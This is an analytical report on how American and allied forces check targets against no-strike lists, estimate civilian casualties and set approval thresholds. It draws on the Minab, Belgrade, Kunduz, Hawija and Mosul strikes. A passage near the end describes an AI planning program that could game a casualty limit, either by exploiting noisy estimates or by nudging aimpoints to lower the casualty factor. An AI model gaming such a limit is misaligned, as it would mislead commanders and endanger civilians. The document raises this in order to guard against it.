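Counts of the dead range from more than 150 to about 180. The safest minimum comes from Airwars (2026), because its researchers identified victims by name, reconstructing family trees to connect siblings and parents. They counted at least 157 killed and 95 wounded at the school and an adjacent pharmacy. Bloomberg reported more than 150 dead, at least 123 of them children. UN and Iranian officials gave a figure of at least 168, according to Livingstone (2026), in *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push*,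 and the Iranian Red Crescent's count reached 175. Bloomberg Government's *Iranian Girls School Investigation Near End, Centcom Chief Says* (2026) put the number at about 180.

President Trump at first blamed Iran. Within two weeks, officials told reporters that a preliminary inquiry pointed to an American missile and outdated intelligence. As of June, the government had said publicly only that the attack "correlated" with American strikes on the Guard's base, and had not officially admitted harming civilians.

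The officer leading the full investigation delivered a first version to Central Command in April, according to lawmakers cited by CNN in a story that Egypt Independent reposted. Senators then tried to block much of Hegseth's travel money until the Pentagon handed over the unredacted report, Associated Press (2026) reported in June. In a July letter, Kaine asked why the school had stayed on the target list and what formal procedures let an analyst challenge a target, and he set a deadline of 14 August for answers. In October, when the report had been nearly finished for months, Bloomberg reported that Hegseth's advisers had told staff to expect no release before the midterm elections on 3 November, according to Crust News' *Hegseth Buries the Minab School Report Until After the Midterms* (2026).

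### Belgrade and Kunduz

The two earlier cases are better documented, because American officials explained both in public within months.

On the night of 7 May 1999, during NATO's air campaign against Yugoslavia, an American B-2 bomber dropped five satellite-guided bombs on the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, killing three people. The intended target, nominated by the CIA, was the headquarters of a Yugoslav arms procurement agency a few hundred metres away. According to both Thomas Pickering, the diplomat sent to Beijing to explain, and George Tenet, the CIA's director, an officer had the headquarters' street address but no coordinates, and worked out a position from the house numbers on parallel streets. That method is good enough for finding one's way on foot, but it led to the wrong building.

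The no-strike check should have caught the mistake. China had moved its embassy in 1996, but the American databases still listed it at the old address in another part of the city. American diplomats had visited the new building, but nobody had given its location to the people who kept the databases. Reviewers checked the target against several databases and found no problem because all of them had the same error. An intelligence officer who suspected that the coordinates were wrong called colleagues in the days before the strike but did not manage to stop it. The Chinese government rejected the American explanation.

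The no-strike list correctly included the hospital run by the aid organisation Médecins Sans Frontières (MSF) in Kunduz, in northern Afghanistan. MSF had given American forces the hospital's coordinates. On 3 October 2015, an American AC-130 gunship nevertheless fired on it for about half an hour, killing 42 people. General John Campbell, who commanded American forces in Afghanistan, described the sequence of events to reporters that November, and Central Command published a redacted report the next spring.

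The gunship had taken off early for what its crew believed was an emergency, without the usual briefing or the no-strike data. An electronic system then failed, so the crew could not receive the data in flight. Their target was an Afghan intelligence building that the Taliban had captured. After someone fired a missile at the aircraft, the crew moved to a wider orbit, and from there the coordinates pointed their sensors at an open field. They looked for the nearest large building that fitted the description, which was the hospital, about 400 metres from the intelligence building.

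About a minute before firing, the crew gave its headquarters the coordinates of the target building. The coordinates matched an entry on the no-strike list, which the headquarters had, but nobody there noticed. MSF telephoned about 12 minutes into the attack, and the headquarters took about 17 more minutes to understand what was happening, by which time the crew had stopped firing.

### What an automatic block would have stopped

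A prohibition of this kind works only if the entry exists, is current, and reaches whoever is about to act, whether a person or a program. At Minab, as far as outsiders can tell, the school had no correct entry in the relevant database. The entry for the embassy in Belgrade was three years out of date. The entry for the Kunduz hospital was accurate but did not reach the crew.

Software could be designed not to pass a target or release a weapon when the coordinates fall on a listed site. Such software would probably have saved the hospital in Kunduz. A program at the headquarters could have compared the crew's coordinates with the no-strike list in well under a second, leaving most of a minute for someone to call off the strike.

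Whether the program would have protected the hospital depends on two details of its design. It would have had to check where the gun was pointing, because the planners' chosen target was legitimate and would have passed. If the program was on the aircraft, the result would also have depended on what it did with no list loaded. If it treated an empty list as "no conflicts", it would have cleared the crew to fire on the hospital. If it blocked firing without a current list, it would have protected the hospital, but on another night it could leave soldiers under attack without support. An armed force has to choose between those risks in advance, and the choice is easy to overlook because it looks like a software setting.

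The same program would have approved the Belgrade strike, because the no-strike list had the embassy's old address and not its new one. It would also have approved the strike in Minab, where the building was listed as military. In both cases it might have done some harm, since a message reading "no conflict with the no-strike list" is more reassuring than no message at all. The reviewers in 1999 already had several clean results, and another from the same data would have added no information.

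Those two strikes show the need for a program that looks for errors in the no-strike list. Some of the targeting specialists in Bloomberg's June investigation suggested automatically checking targets against public services such as Google Maps and sending any anomaly to a person. For Minab, the school's website would have been enough to reveal the error. In 1999, the equivalent check would have been to ask diplomats who had been to the embassy.

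The extra work looks bearable. If such a program had flagged 5 percent of a thousand targets on the first day of the Iran campaign, and each flag had taken an analyst 20 minutes to settle, the work would have taken about 17 hours of analysts' time in total. An enemy who learned of the check could label its barracks as kindergartens on public maps, so a match should put a target on hold until someone has looked at it, but should not automatically add the place to the no-strike list. The check also wouldn't help protect a family sheltering in a house that isn't marked on any map.

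Any of these programs also depends on who can edit the data. The rule that only the combatant commander or a designee may change a site's status applies to people with ranks. Software needs the same rule built into its permissions, so that a program that proposes targets can read the no-strike list but not change it. Flagging a target that may need protection, however, should be easy. The analyst in 2019 had no power to protect the school, and probably should not have been able to rewrite the target list alone. But a note from any analyst, in any connected tool, could suspend a target until someone answers it, although some targets would then stay suspended for no good reason.

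Another remedy is to have target entries expire after a year unless somebody confirms them, so that no commander could inherit a label from a decade earlier. At Minab, staff returned to the entry several times and renewed it, so an expiry date would have made no difference unless renewal had required a new picture of the site and the name of the person who had looked at it.

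## Estimating civilian harm before a strike

A target can pass every check so far and still be next to somebody's home. Even if the warehouse does hold rockets and the no-strike list is accurate, the bomb could still hurt families in the houses across the road. Before the commander decides, an analyst has to estimate how many of them it would hurt.

American forces use a standard method for this, collateral damage estimation (CDE). In their 2015 instruction, the Joint Chiefs of Staff reduce it to five questions:

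1. Has someone positively identified the target?
2. Are there civilians, protected buildings, human shields or hazards such as stored chemicals within the weapon's reach?
3. Could a different weapon, or a different way of using this one, spare them and still accomplish the mission?
4. If not, how many civilian casualties is the attack likely to cause?
5. Is that harm excessive in relation to the expected military advantage, and does a higher commander have to decide?

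The later edition from July 2024, which students get from a site for military and government users, may have different distances and limits. But the Joint Targeting School's *Collateral Damage Estimation Qualification Course Syllabus* (2026) still lists five levels of analysis under the same names, and schools run by NATO, Canada, France, Australia and the Netherlands use the same material.

### The five levels

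At each of the first four levels, the analyst marks out a danger area around the target and looks for anything civilian inside it. If there is nothing, the result is "low", the analysis normally stops, and forces may attack under that level's restrictions. If there is something, the result is "high", and the analyst moves on and assumes a more specific weapon, usually with a smaller danger area. A final result of "high" is possible only at Level 5.

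For the warehouse, Level 1 starts with a single distance that covers nearly every non-nuclear weapon in the American inventory. The analyst measures this distance outward from the warehouse walls and searches images of the area inside it for houses, tents, clinics and anything else people might use. If the images are more than 90 days old, the analyst must warn the commander of the added risk. (If that rule still applied in 2026, and staff estimated the damage at Minab from the images from about 2019, the commander should have received that warning.) The houses across the road are inside the area, so the result is high.

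At Level 2, the analyst assumes a precision-guided weapon without choosing one, and uses the largest radius in that class. At Level 3, the analyst bases the estimate on a specific warhead and fuze. A delay fuze lets the bomb enter the ground or building before it explodes, so that earth or walls absorb many of the fragments, although the explosion also throws debris from the crater. For unguided bombs and artillery, the analyst goes straight from Level 1 to Level 3.

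Through Level 3, the analyst assumes that civilians are standing in the open. At Level 4, the analyst assumes they are indoors, where the main danger is that the blast brings the building down on them, and so has to find out what the houses are made of. If the houses are still too close, or if people gather outdoors within the Level 3 area, the analyst goes on to Level 5 and estimates casualties.

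| Level | What the analyst assumes | Limit for a "low" result | Restrictions that come with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Almost any conventional weapon | Under 10 percent chance of serious wounds | None |
| 2 | Any precision-guided weapon of a given type | Same | Precision-guided weapons only |
| 3 | One warhead and fuze | Same | That warhead or one with a smaller radius, sometimes with a delay fuze |
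| 4 | One warhead, with civilians indoors | Under 1 percent structural damage | Usually an explosion inside the target or fully underground; no cluster munitions |
| 5 | A number of people in each affected place | Casualty estimate no higher than the limit in the rules of engagement | All of the above that apply, and sometimes a time of day |

Some targets need a casualty estimate regardless of the distances involved. For example, a power station that serves both an army base and a town is a dual-use target, and the analyst counts everyone inside as a civilian casualty unless intelligence shows otherwise.

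The restrictions have drawbacks. A bomb that explodes underground may leave the target standing, and a fixed approach heading may take the aircraft over enemy air defences. The Joint Chiefs therefore let the analyst stop at the first level that gives a low result. This is sensible because it saves time and keeps crews safe, but the resulting plan, though acceptable, isn't necessarily the one that would harm the fewest people. If a target in open country passes at Level 1, the commander can use almost any bomb in the inventory, even if a much smaller one would do, and has to ask for further analysis to reduce the harm.

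### What a "low" estimate permits

At Levels 1 to 3, the danger area ends where a standing, unprotected person in a summer uniform on open, rolling ground has less than a 10 percent chance of a serious wound. If twenty people stood just beyond that line, each with a 5 percent chance of a serious wound, the bomb would seriously wound one of them on average, and the estimate would still be low.

The Joint Chiefs define the Level 4 limit in two ways, as less than 1 percent "fractional structural damage" and as less than a 1 percent probability of such damage. The first could allow certain but very slight damage to a house, while the second could allow a small chance of collapse. Both use damage to buildings as a proxy for injury to people. The Joint Chiefs acknowledge that nobody has characterised the effects of debris thrown by the blast, although operational experience has shown that it is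 a significant hazard to civilians.

The distance itself is the collateral effects radius. It combines the reach of the warhead's main effect, such as its fragments, with the total error, an allowance for the weapon landing in the wrong place. Total error has two parts. Delivery error is the radius around the aimpoint within which 90 percent of weapons should land. Target location error is the distance within which the true target lies 90 percent of the time, given the coordinates. The method combines them as follows:

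total error = √(delivery error² + target location error²)

If the delivery error were 6 metres and the location error 8 metres, to use hypothetical figures, the total error would be √(36 + 64), or 10 metres. This is less than their sum because the two errors sometimes partly cancel. If fragments are dangerous out to 100 metres and the total error is simply added, the danger radius is 110 metres.

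The real radii are in restricted tables. The people who compile them try to err on the safe side by assuming the least accurate guidance system for each precision warhead and rounding the results up. Still, the 90 percent figures imply that roughly one weapon in ten will land beyond the allowance, even without a malfunction.

Planners can shrink the danger area or move it. Most fragments fly forward from a bomb, so an approach parallel to the houses is safer than one towards them. Planners may also aim at the end of the warehouse farthest from the houses, and other buildings may shield the houses. A fuze that sets the bomb off in the air reduces blast damage to nearby buildings but spreads fragments more effectively among people outdoors, so planners need to know where the neighbours will be.

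### Counting casualties

At Level 5 the analyst calculates a casualty estimate for each affected place:

casualty estimate = (affected square feet ÷ 1,000) × population density × casualty factor

Suppose the row of houses is 50 feet long, 40 feet deep and two storeys high, which gives 4,000 square feet of floor space. If half of that floor space falls inside the danger area, 2,000 square feet are affected. This example uses invented population densities of 5 people per 1,000 square feet by day, when many residents are out, and 10 by night.

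The casualty factor has only two values. It is 0.25 for a building that only the outer half of the radius touches, and 1.0 if any part of the building is in the inner half. It is also 1.0 for places outdoors and for dual-use targets. With the houses in the outer half, the estimates are:

- by day, 2 × 5 × 0.25 = 2.5, which the analyst rounds up to 3;
- by night, 2 × 10 × 0.25 = 5.

The analyst compares the day and night casualty estimates with the non-combatant casualty cut-off value (NCV), the number above which a strike needs higher approval. If the NCV is 3, only the daytime strike is within the limit, and the result is "CDE 5 Low" with the restriction "day attack only".

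If one corner of the houses were in the inner half of the radius, the factor would be 1.0 and the estimates would be 10 by day and 20 by night. Both exceed the limit, so the result would be "CDE 5 High", and the decision would normally go to the secretary of defense or the president. Yet moving the aimpoint by a metre or two could take that corner out of the inner half and divide the estimate by four, while making the people in the houses hardly any safer.

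The densities matter just as much. The Joint Chiefs have the regional commands keep tables of standard maximum densities for homes, schools, factories and other places, with separate figures for day, night and events such as religious holidays. Analysts may replace these figures with observed densities for as long as observation continues. If relatives who fled the fighting have moved in across the road and the daytime density is really 15, the estimate should have been 8 instead of 3, and analysts could not detect the mistake from the arithmetic.

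### What the method leaves out

The Joint Chiefs are open about what the estimate does not cover:

- **Passers-by.** The method omits people walking or driving past, because nobody can reliably predict them. Analysts must include crowds they can foresee, such as the spectators at a football match.
- **Malfunctions.** The analyst assumes that the weapon and its guidance work as designed, and that the crew delivers it as planned.
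- **Secondary explosions.** Ammunition or fuel at the target may explode too, and the Joint Chiefs think that nobody can consistently measure or predict the damage.
- **Unusual ground.** The radii assume soft soil and rolling terrain. On flat, open ground the danger can reach significantly further.
- **Many guns.** The instruction doesn't require an estimate for tank cannon or for aircraft guns of up to 105 mm. AC-130 gunships like the one at Kunduz carry guns of this sort.

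Most of these omissions make the estimate too low. The method uses cautious figures for what it covers and leaves out the rest, so a commander who is told "three casualties" can't tell from the number whether the caution or the omissions matter more in a given case. The rockets are the reason for bombing the warehouse, yet the estimate leaves out the harm they could cause by exploding. The Joint Chiefs ask only that commanders "remain cognizant" of the additional risk.

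### Hawija

On the night of 2 June 2015, two Dutch F-16s bombed two sheds in the Iraqi town of Hawija, where Islamic State was turning vehicles into armoured bombs. Planners had predicted that no civilians would die. The explosives in the sheds blew up, destroying buildings far beyond the target. The official Dutch inquiry, the Commissie van Onderzoek Wapeninzet Hawija (2026), estimated that at least 70 civilians died and concluded that intelligence services had failed to notice how many explosives were there. PAX's *Committee Sorgdrager* puts the number at 85 or more.

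Treffers (2020), in *Airwars learns that another Coalition ally had refused to conduct deadly Hawijah*, quotes an internal Dutch memo on the Hawijah strike. According to the memo, planners looked at earlier attacks on similar targets and concluded that the damage could exceed the estimate. But they expected the damage to stay inside the industrial area, where at night it would harm only property. The Dutch officer with a veto over the strike judged this acceptable, and the Dutch moved the attack from nine in the evening to midnight.

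Both assumptions were wrong. Two days after the strike, the coalition calculated that the sheds had probably held more than 18,000 kilograms of explosives. The blast damaged over 400 buildings. Airwars has pointed out that the area was not purely industrial. The Commissie van Onderzoek Wapeninzet Hawija found that Dutch and American personnel should have known that people lived as well as worked there, and that families displaced by the war had increased the number of residents.

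The commission nevertheless thought the Dutch had acted carefully in waiting until midnight. That is fair given what they believed, since workshops empty at night. But the delay may have made things worse for the families sleeping in the industrial zone, because more people are home at night. An analyst using the Level 5 worksheet can make the same error. If they enter "light manufacturing" for a workshop full of displaced people, they will get the low night-time density of a factory.

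Hawija, usually described as a case of secondary explosions, is a good test of the method's failure to account for them. The planners recognised this gap and judged the risk informally, but they judged it poorly, and the official prediction of civilian harm was still zero. The commission also concluded that the responsible American commander, who had limited intelligence and knew there were homes nearby, consciously took a risk. The commander thought it justified because Islamic State's vehicle bombs were killing so many people.

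The Dutch might not have taken part if they had assigned different people to review strikes. According to the main report of the Commissie van Onderzoek Wapeninzet Hawija (2025), the Dutch officers who held the veto at the coalition's air headquarters in Qatar were pilots, with no lawyer or intelligence specialist beside them. They could approve strikes up to "CDE 5 Low", which the Dutch took to mean that no civilians would be hurt. They were supposed to refuse anything above that level or consult their superiors. Denmark sent a lawyer and an intelligence officer to the same headquarters from the start. When the Danes turned a strike down, it was usually because the intelligence officer thought the evidence was too weak.

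A senior military official told Airwars that at least one other ally had refused to bomb Hawija. Just Security's *The Netherlands Apologizes for Involvement in Hawija Airstrike and Lays Out Further* (2025) adds that the Dutch could not independently verify the American intelligence. They could check whether the estimate of civilian harm was within their limit, but had little basis for questioning the estimate itself.

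### Predictions and outcomes

People disagree about how far armed forces compare these predictions with what their bombs actually do. The Joint Chiefs have some evidence that they learn from experience. They draw the method's data from weapons tests, computer models and observations in combat, and they revised the instruction in 2015 to include lessons from five operations. Specialists reissue the tables of radii every year.

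Most of that, though, concerns weapons. Tests on a range can measure how far fragments fly, but not how many people were asleep in a house. To check a casualty estimate, somebody has to find out who died and compare the count with the prediction. The published standards for analysts don't depend on this comparison. Candidates have to score 80 percent on two exams, then make "accurate" estimates while supervised by a certified analyst. An estimate counts as accurate if it matches what another analyst gets using the same method. The Joint Targeting School also leads reviews of the other schools every two years to keep their teaching consistent. These measures help ensure that two analysts will give the same estimate for the same warehouse, but they don't show that the estimate is right.

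Comparing predicted and actual civilian harm should have been easy at Hawija, because the prediction was zero. The Dutch military's operations centre recorded in an internal memo that a flight the day after the strike had found more damage than expected (Defensie Operatiecentrum, 2016). Yet according to Just Security, the Dutch detachment's commander had ticked "no" on the form that asked about suspected civilian harm, because there was no "hard evidence". The defence minister of the time repeatedly misinformed parliament, according to DutchNews' *Defence minister misinformed parliament on bombing of Hawija* (2025).

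The defence ministry told the inquiry that personnel had recorded over video from the next day's flight because they judged it not worth keeping. In March 2025 the video turned up at a Dutch air base. It showed that the bombing had destroyed parts of the neighbouring residential districts as well as industrial buildings.

Even a good method of estimating casualties will sometimes be badly wrong, so one large error doesn't prove that a method is poor. A more useful test would be to count how many of the strikes with a predicted casualty figure of zero killed someone, then do the same for the strikes with a prediction of three. The results would be useful only if investigators looked for casualties after every strike, including those that seemed to go well. The Dutch were still working towards this in January 2026. *Onderzoeksrapport 'Mosul'* (2026), an internal inquiry into a Dutch strike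 on Mosul ten years earlier, recommended that the defence ministry consider monitoring local media and other outside sources for signs of harm soon after an attack.

### From worksheets to AI

The calculation is simple enough that software has long done it. The current American course uses a program called DCIDE, which comes with supporting imagery. The Joint Targeting School devotes one hour of a five-day course to automation, after the exams, and doesn't test it. The school says this is because some schools have limited software.

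Every analyst has to learn to work without the automated program. This may not be deliberate, but it helps, because someone who has worked through dozens of cases by hand is more likely to notice when the program gives an absurd answer. The exam also suggests that the arithmetic takes little time, since students with an electronic worksheet get 90 minutes and students with a calculator get 105. Most of the work is presumably in deciding what each building is, who is in it and which rule applies.

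*Leveraging AI to Mitigate Civilian Harm*, the 2022 study of past incidents, proposes AI programs that would alert crews to civilians passing through the target area and to changes since the staff made their estimate. The estimation method leaves out passers-by, and its results go out of date. Just Security reports that, in what appears to be the Mosul case, seven weeks passed between the estimate and the strike. By then the fighters had apparently left the building, and two families were moving out. The strike killed everyone inside. The coalition's rules allowed the use of an estimate that old. A program that compared new images with old ones could have given someone a reason to look again.

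A warning can be useful even after a bomb has been released. In October 2014 a Dutch pilot had already released a laser-guided bomb when two unidentified vehicles appeared near the target, and the pilot steered the bomb onto waste ground, according to the Commissie van Onderzoek Wapeninzet Hawija. But a pilot can't redirect a satellite-guided bomb like this. In planned strikes, crews often release their weapons from kilometres away, too far to see whether anyone is near the target, and the coalition didn't have enough drones to watch every attack. A program that detects civilians can help only if a camera is in the right place and somebody has at least a few seconds to act on what the program finds.

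A detector also can't detect people through a roof. In September 2015, another Dutch strike in Mosul hit the home of Basim Razzo's family and killed four people. Coalition analysts had mistaken the house for an Islamic State headquarters, partly because they saw no women or children in 95 minutes of video, as Treffers recounts. Razzo said that his wife and daughter stayed indoors because of the heat and because Islamic State made them cover themselves. Even a perfect detector would have found no women or children in that video. If it reported "no civilians detected", a hurried officer might well take that to mean that no civilians were there.

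A more ambitious system would produce the whole estimate. It might identify building materials from images, infer from phone signals how many people sleep in each house, and try thousands of combinations of bomb, fuze, approach and hour. In principle, this would improve on using two casualty factors and a table of densities. The Joint Chiefs say that working out what nearby buildings are made of is slow and demanding. A program that did it in seconds could test options that a tired analyst would never reach, and some would spare people.

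One problem, which better algorithms won't fix, is the training data. A model learns to predict casualties from records of past casualties. If the record for Hawija has "no" in the box for suspected civilian harm, the model learns that bombing a vehicle-bomb factory beside homes is safe.

The other problem arises from searching for a plan that meets a limit. Suppose every available plan would really cause 5 casualties, but the program's estimates vary at random between 2 and 8. If it tries a thousand plans against a limit of 3, it will find and recommend plenty that seem to pass but are no safer than the rest. It might also learn to nudge the aimpoint until the casualty factor falls from 1.0 to 0.25. Human planners can do both, but more slowly. One remedy is to have a separate model, which the planning program cannot query, make a fresh estimate for the chosen plan.

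The case for AI is strongest where it gives people another reason to stop or look again, because a false alarm then leads only to a delay or a missed target. The case is weaker where AI mainly makes estimates faster, because the benefit depends on how commanders use the time saved. If software halved the civilian deaths per strike but enabled three times as many strikes, total civilian deaths would rise by half.

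### When the number makes the decision

A broader objection to the method, with or without AI, is that its numbers displace judgement. Proportionality requires a commander to weigh expected harm against expected advantage, and no formula does that. The Joint Chiefs agree, warning that the values are not "ground truth" and that nobody should present a Level 5 estimate as a precise count. They also insist that the method alone should not hold up an attack on a lawful target.

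Even so, the judgement tends to be left out. The fifth basic question covers both whether the harm would be excessive and whether a higher commander must decide, but the Joint Chiefs repeat only the second part in their instructions for Level 5. The analyst compares the casualty estimate with the limit to determine who may approve the strike. A busy staff could easily treat a result under the limit as proof that the harm is proportionate, though killing three people to destroy an empty truck may well be excessive. The Dutch veto worked in much the same way at Hawija. Since the predicted number of civilian casualties was zero, the officer in Qatar could approve the strike without asking anyone more senior whether it was worth the risk.

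Abandoning numerical estimates would probably make matters worse. Without one, a commander could call the risk "acceptable" and nobody could later show how wrong that was. The inquiry into Hawija could at least compare the prediction of zero deaths with the 70 or more that occurred. Making an estimate also requires someone to ask who lives in the houses across the road.

It would be better to report the number with its main assumptions. The Joint Chiefs already require analysts to tell commanders about the assumptions and uncertainties behind any measures to reduce the harm, and the same rule could apply to an AI system's whole estimate. For Hawija, the result might have read, "No casualties, if there is little explosive in the sheds and nobody sleeps in the workshops." The officer in Qatar would then have had two claims to check before midnight, and could have asked someone who knew the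 town whether people slept in the workshops.

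## Casualty thresholds and who may approve a strike

The casualty estimate also determines whose approval a strike needs, which is why a single Dutch officer could approve the bombing of Hawija. Armed forces use the term "target engagement authority" for the person who may approve a particular strike.

### From estimate to signature

The casualty estimates for the rocket warehouse were 3 by day and 5 by night. With a non-combatant casualty cut-off value (NCV) of 3, the target engagement authority could approve a daytime attack. With an NCV of 2, even the daytime attack would be "CDE 5 High". Under the 2015 instruction from the Joint Chiefs of Staff, such a strike goes through Sensitive Target Approval and Review (STAR), in which the secretary of defense or the president decides.

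When the NCV is zero, a strike needs higher approval even if the formula gives 0.1 casualties, because analysts round the total up to the next whole number.

Some targets need that approval even if nobody expects civilian casualties. A target near a border is sensitive if the weapon's effects would reach the neighbouring country. In its 2009 slides, the Joint Staff also counts a target as sensitive if striking it could have serious political consequences.

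As an exception, the Joint Chiefs let superiors delegate the decision. The president or the secretary of defense normally sets the NCV for each operation and may let lower commanders approve strikes above it. If neither sets one, the regional commander can. The published procedure therefore describes how the limit works, but not what it was in a given war or who could approve strikes above it.

A few of these thresholds have become public anyway. The limit was 30 for the invasion of Iraq in 2003. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (Drinkall, 2025) cites a reported figure of 35 for urban strikes in Afghanistan in 2008. In the war against Islamic State, the limit was zero for most targets until the rules loosened at the end of 2016, according to the trade publication Defense Daily.

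### A trigger, an allowance and a legal test

The NCV determines when a strike needs approval from someone more senior. People often mistake it for the number of civilians that troops may kill. The legal test of proportionality is separate, and compares the harm to civilians with the military advantage, which the NCV does not take into account. If the NCV is 20, killing 19 civilians to destroy a crate of rifles needs no higher approval under the NCV, but it is surely excessive and therefore illegal. Killing 25 to stop a missile launch against a crowded city does need higher approval, but may well be lawful.

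Commanders can partly correct for this by setting different casualty limits for different targets. Peter Gersten, a retired air force officer who helped run the campaign against Islamic State, told Defense Daily that the limit would be 30 for Osama bin Laden and was typically zero for a low-level commander.

Gersten also described where the limits came from. On 7 October 2001, the first day of the war in Afghanistan, Gersten was leading the cell that ran Predator drone operations when a drone found the Taliban leader, Mullah Omar, leaving a house in Kandahar with four other people. Gersten believed they were bodyguards, but a military lawyer in Florida said nobody could prove it, and Omar drove away. Some months later, Central Command held a conference to agree on numbers in advance. If the limit was six and four people were around the target, the general could fire and the lawyer would have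 to stand down. By this account, commanders wanted the limit because it would give them more freedom to strike.

A casualty threshold that sends strikes to a superior for approval can become mere permission if the superior always says yes. In 2015 and 2016 Gersten sometimes needed permission to risk 14 or 15 civilian casualties, and would wake General Lloyd Austin, who then ran Central Command. Austin agreed "100 times out of 100". That doesn't prove the rule had no effect, because Gersten may have called only about strong cases, and the prospect of waking a four-star general at night probably discouraged weak ones. Measuring the rule's effect would require a record of the strikes that officers considered but never proposed.

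The NCV also applies to each target separately. Ten strikes with an estimate of 3 casualties each could cause 30 casualties without anyone senior hearing of them, while a single strike with an estimate of 30 might go to the president for approval.

### The Pentagon drops the number

In 2018 the Pentagon removed the NCV from its collateral damage method. A spokesman told Defense Daily that the military had not found such values "to be either effective or useful". The comparison of estimate and NCV described above therefore predates this change, and it is unclear what now separates a low result from a high one at Level 5. Rules of engagement can still reserve some strikes for senior officers.

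Sarah Holewinski of Human Rights Watch, who had advised the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, argued that setting a numerical limit forces commanders to discuss what harm is acceptable before they enter a war. Chris Woods, then the director of Airwars, said there was strong evidence that lower limits led to better outcomes for civilians, though the article gives no figures. David Deptula, a retired general, thought a limit of zero went far beyond what the law requires and prolonged the war, giving Islamic State more time to commit atrocities.

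Marc Garlasco, a former Pentagon targeter who now advises PAX, objected instead that the military didn't compare predicted deaths with actual ones. In 2003, Garlasco's own team had used old census figures for Iraq. Comparing an estimate with an exact limit achieves little if nobody can trust the estimate.

On 17 March 2017, an American strike in the al-Jadidah district of Mosul targeted two snipers on the second floor of a building. According to the Pentagon, the bomb also set off explosives that Islamic State had planted, and more than 100 civilians died. Bad weather had kept drones from filming the building for two days. The target engagement authority, Brigadier General John Richardson, did not know that civilians were there, and the investigating officer concluded that he would have refused the strike if he had known. A limit on casualties could not have helped, because the casualty estimate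 Richardson received was wrong.

Garlasco's objection is a good reason to check the estimates, as the researcher Larry Lewis urged in the same article. It is a weaker reason to drop the limit, because a commander without an NCV still has to rely on the same estimates.

### Strikes outside war zones since 2013

For strikes on suspected terrorists away from conventional battlefields, presidents have argued more about who decides than about casualty numbers. CBS News' *Trump eases rules on military raids and airstrikes* describes a leaked 2013 study of the process used for Yemen and Somalia in 2011 and 2012. Seven decision makers, including the president, had to approve a strike, and a single objection stopped it. Two independent forms of intelligence also had to establish the target's identity.

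In May 2013 the Obama administration issued written rules that set the near-certainty standard that applied in Somalia until 2017 and sent disagreements between agencies to the president. In 2017 the first Trump administration replaced them with its Principles, Standards, and Procedures (PSP). Under the PSP, the White House approved a plan for each country, and commanders could then approve individual strikes. The ACLU's *Trump's Secret Rules for Drone Strikes and Presidents' Unchecked License to Kill* points out that the published text of the PSP does not mention "areas outside of active hostilities", the category that had determined where Obama's limits applied.

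American drone strikes became more frequent before the rules changed. In the first three months of 2017, with no new executive order yet issued, they averaged about one a day, compared with one every 5.4 days under Obama, according to figures in the Stimson Center's *New US Drone Policy*. A process that relies on senior officials to refuse approval can become less strict simply because the officials change.

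President Biden returned strike approval to the White House in 2021 and made the change permanent in October 2022. Outside Iraq and Syria, strikes on suspected militants required the president's permission and near certainty that they would harm no civilians, according to Kokotakis (2023).

Trump rescinded that policy on 30 January 2025 and reinstated the PSP, which has been the framework ever since, according to the White House's *Report on the Legal and Policy Frameworks* (2026). In February 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth signed a directive that gave commanders more freedom to choose targets. Air Force Times' *Trump administration eases restrictions on military airstrikes* (2025) reports that high-ranking officers could now attack without White House approval if the target already had an official terrorist designation. The official it quotes said military leaders had found the old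 process too slow for targets that might soon move. A senior defence official told CBS News that the change could weaken terrorist groups faster but also raised the risk of flawed decisions and civilian deaths.

Under a rule of this kind, each new terrorist designation enlarges the set of people whom officers may attack on their own authority. The administration has since designated drug-trafficking groups as terrorist organisations and attacked them at sea, although the White House says the president ordered those strikes.

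Africa Command reported about ten strikes in Somalia in 2024, the last full year under Biden's rules. DeCamp counted at least 104 there in part of 2026. The new rules probably explain some of the increase, but American forces were also supporting a Somali campaign against the local branch of Islamic State.

### Tighter and looser rules in Afghanistan

Afghanistan provides better evidence, because the United Nations counted civilian deaths there for years and the rules changed in both directions.

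In July 2009 General Stanley McChrystal, who commanded NATO's forces in Afghanistan, issued a tactical directive that told leaders to limit air strikes on homes and other places where civilians were likely to be. The published part set no numerical limit on civilian casualties, and troops kept the right to defend themselves. In 2017 Defense Secretary James Mattis loosened American rules by dropping a requirement that the enemy be close to American or Afghan forces before aircraft could attack.

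The table compares a year before each change with a year after it. The death counts come from the UN and the weapon counts from the American air force, rounded for the first two years.

| | Civilians killed in air strikes | Weapons released | Deaths per 100 weapons |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2008, before the directive | 552 | about 5,000 | 11 |
| 2010, after the directive | 171 | about 5,100 | 3 |
| 2016, before the loosening | 127 | 1,337 | 9.5 |
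| 2019, after the loosening | 546 | 7,423 | 7.4 |

After 2009, aircraft released about as many weapons as before but killed less than a third as many civilians. This is consistent with crews no longer bombing houses but still bombing fighters in open country. After 2017, the number of weapons released rose more than fivefold and civilian deaths rose more than fourfold. The looser rules seem to have led to many more strikes without increasing the average number of civilians killed per weapon.

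Both comparisons have confounders. McChrystal's predecessor had already tightened the rules in late 2008, and one strike at Azizabad that August caused about 90 of the year's deaths by the UN's count. Tens of thousands of extra troops arrived before the end of 2010, and soldiers on the ground can often see who is in a house. After 2017, the United States was trying to force the Taliban to negotiate, and it had more aircraft to spare as the war against Islamic State wound down. The UN's counts for the earlier pair of years also include deaths caused by Afghan government forces, though these had few armed aircraft.

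The directive also had drawbacks. Some soldiers complained that they could not get air support when they needed it. Total civilian deaths in the war rose from 2008 to 2010 because the insurgents killed more people.

Even so, a drop of more than two-thirds with no fall in bombing is hard to explain without the directive. It shows that orders from the top can change what happens to civilians, but not that a casualty threshold would have the same effect, because both changes concerned where and when aircraft could attack.

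### Israel after 7 October 2023

In April 2024 the Israeli magazine +972 published an investigation based on interviews with anonymous intelligence officers. The officers said that in the first weeks of the Gaza war, the army allowed strikes to kill up to 15 or 20 civilians for each junior Hamas member marked by the Lavender program, and that it sometimes accepted more than 100 civilian deaths for a senior commander.

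The New York Times published its own investigation that December. It interviewed more than 100 soldiers and officials, including over 25 who had helped to select and vet targets, according to Country News' *Israel loosened rules at start of Gaza war*. The Times found that immediately after the Hamas attack, the army let mid-ranking officers order strikes that put up to 20 civilians at risk, according to Reuters' *Israeli military loosened rules of engagement at start of Gaza war*. The Jerusalem Post adds that on a few occasions, commanders approved strikes on Hamas leaders that could have killed 100 civilians. The Times also found that the army often failed to review the harm to civilians afterwards.

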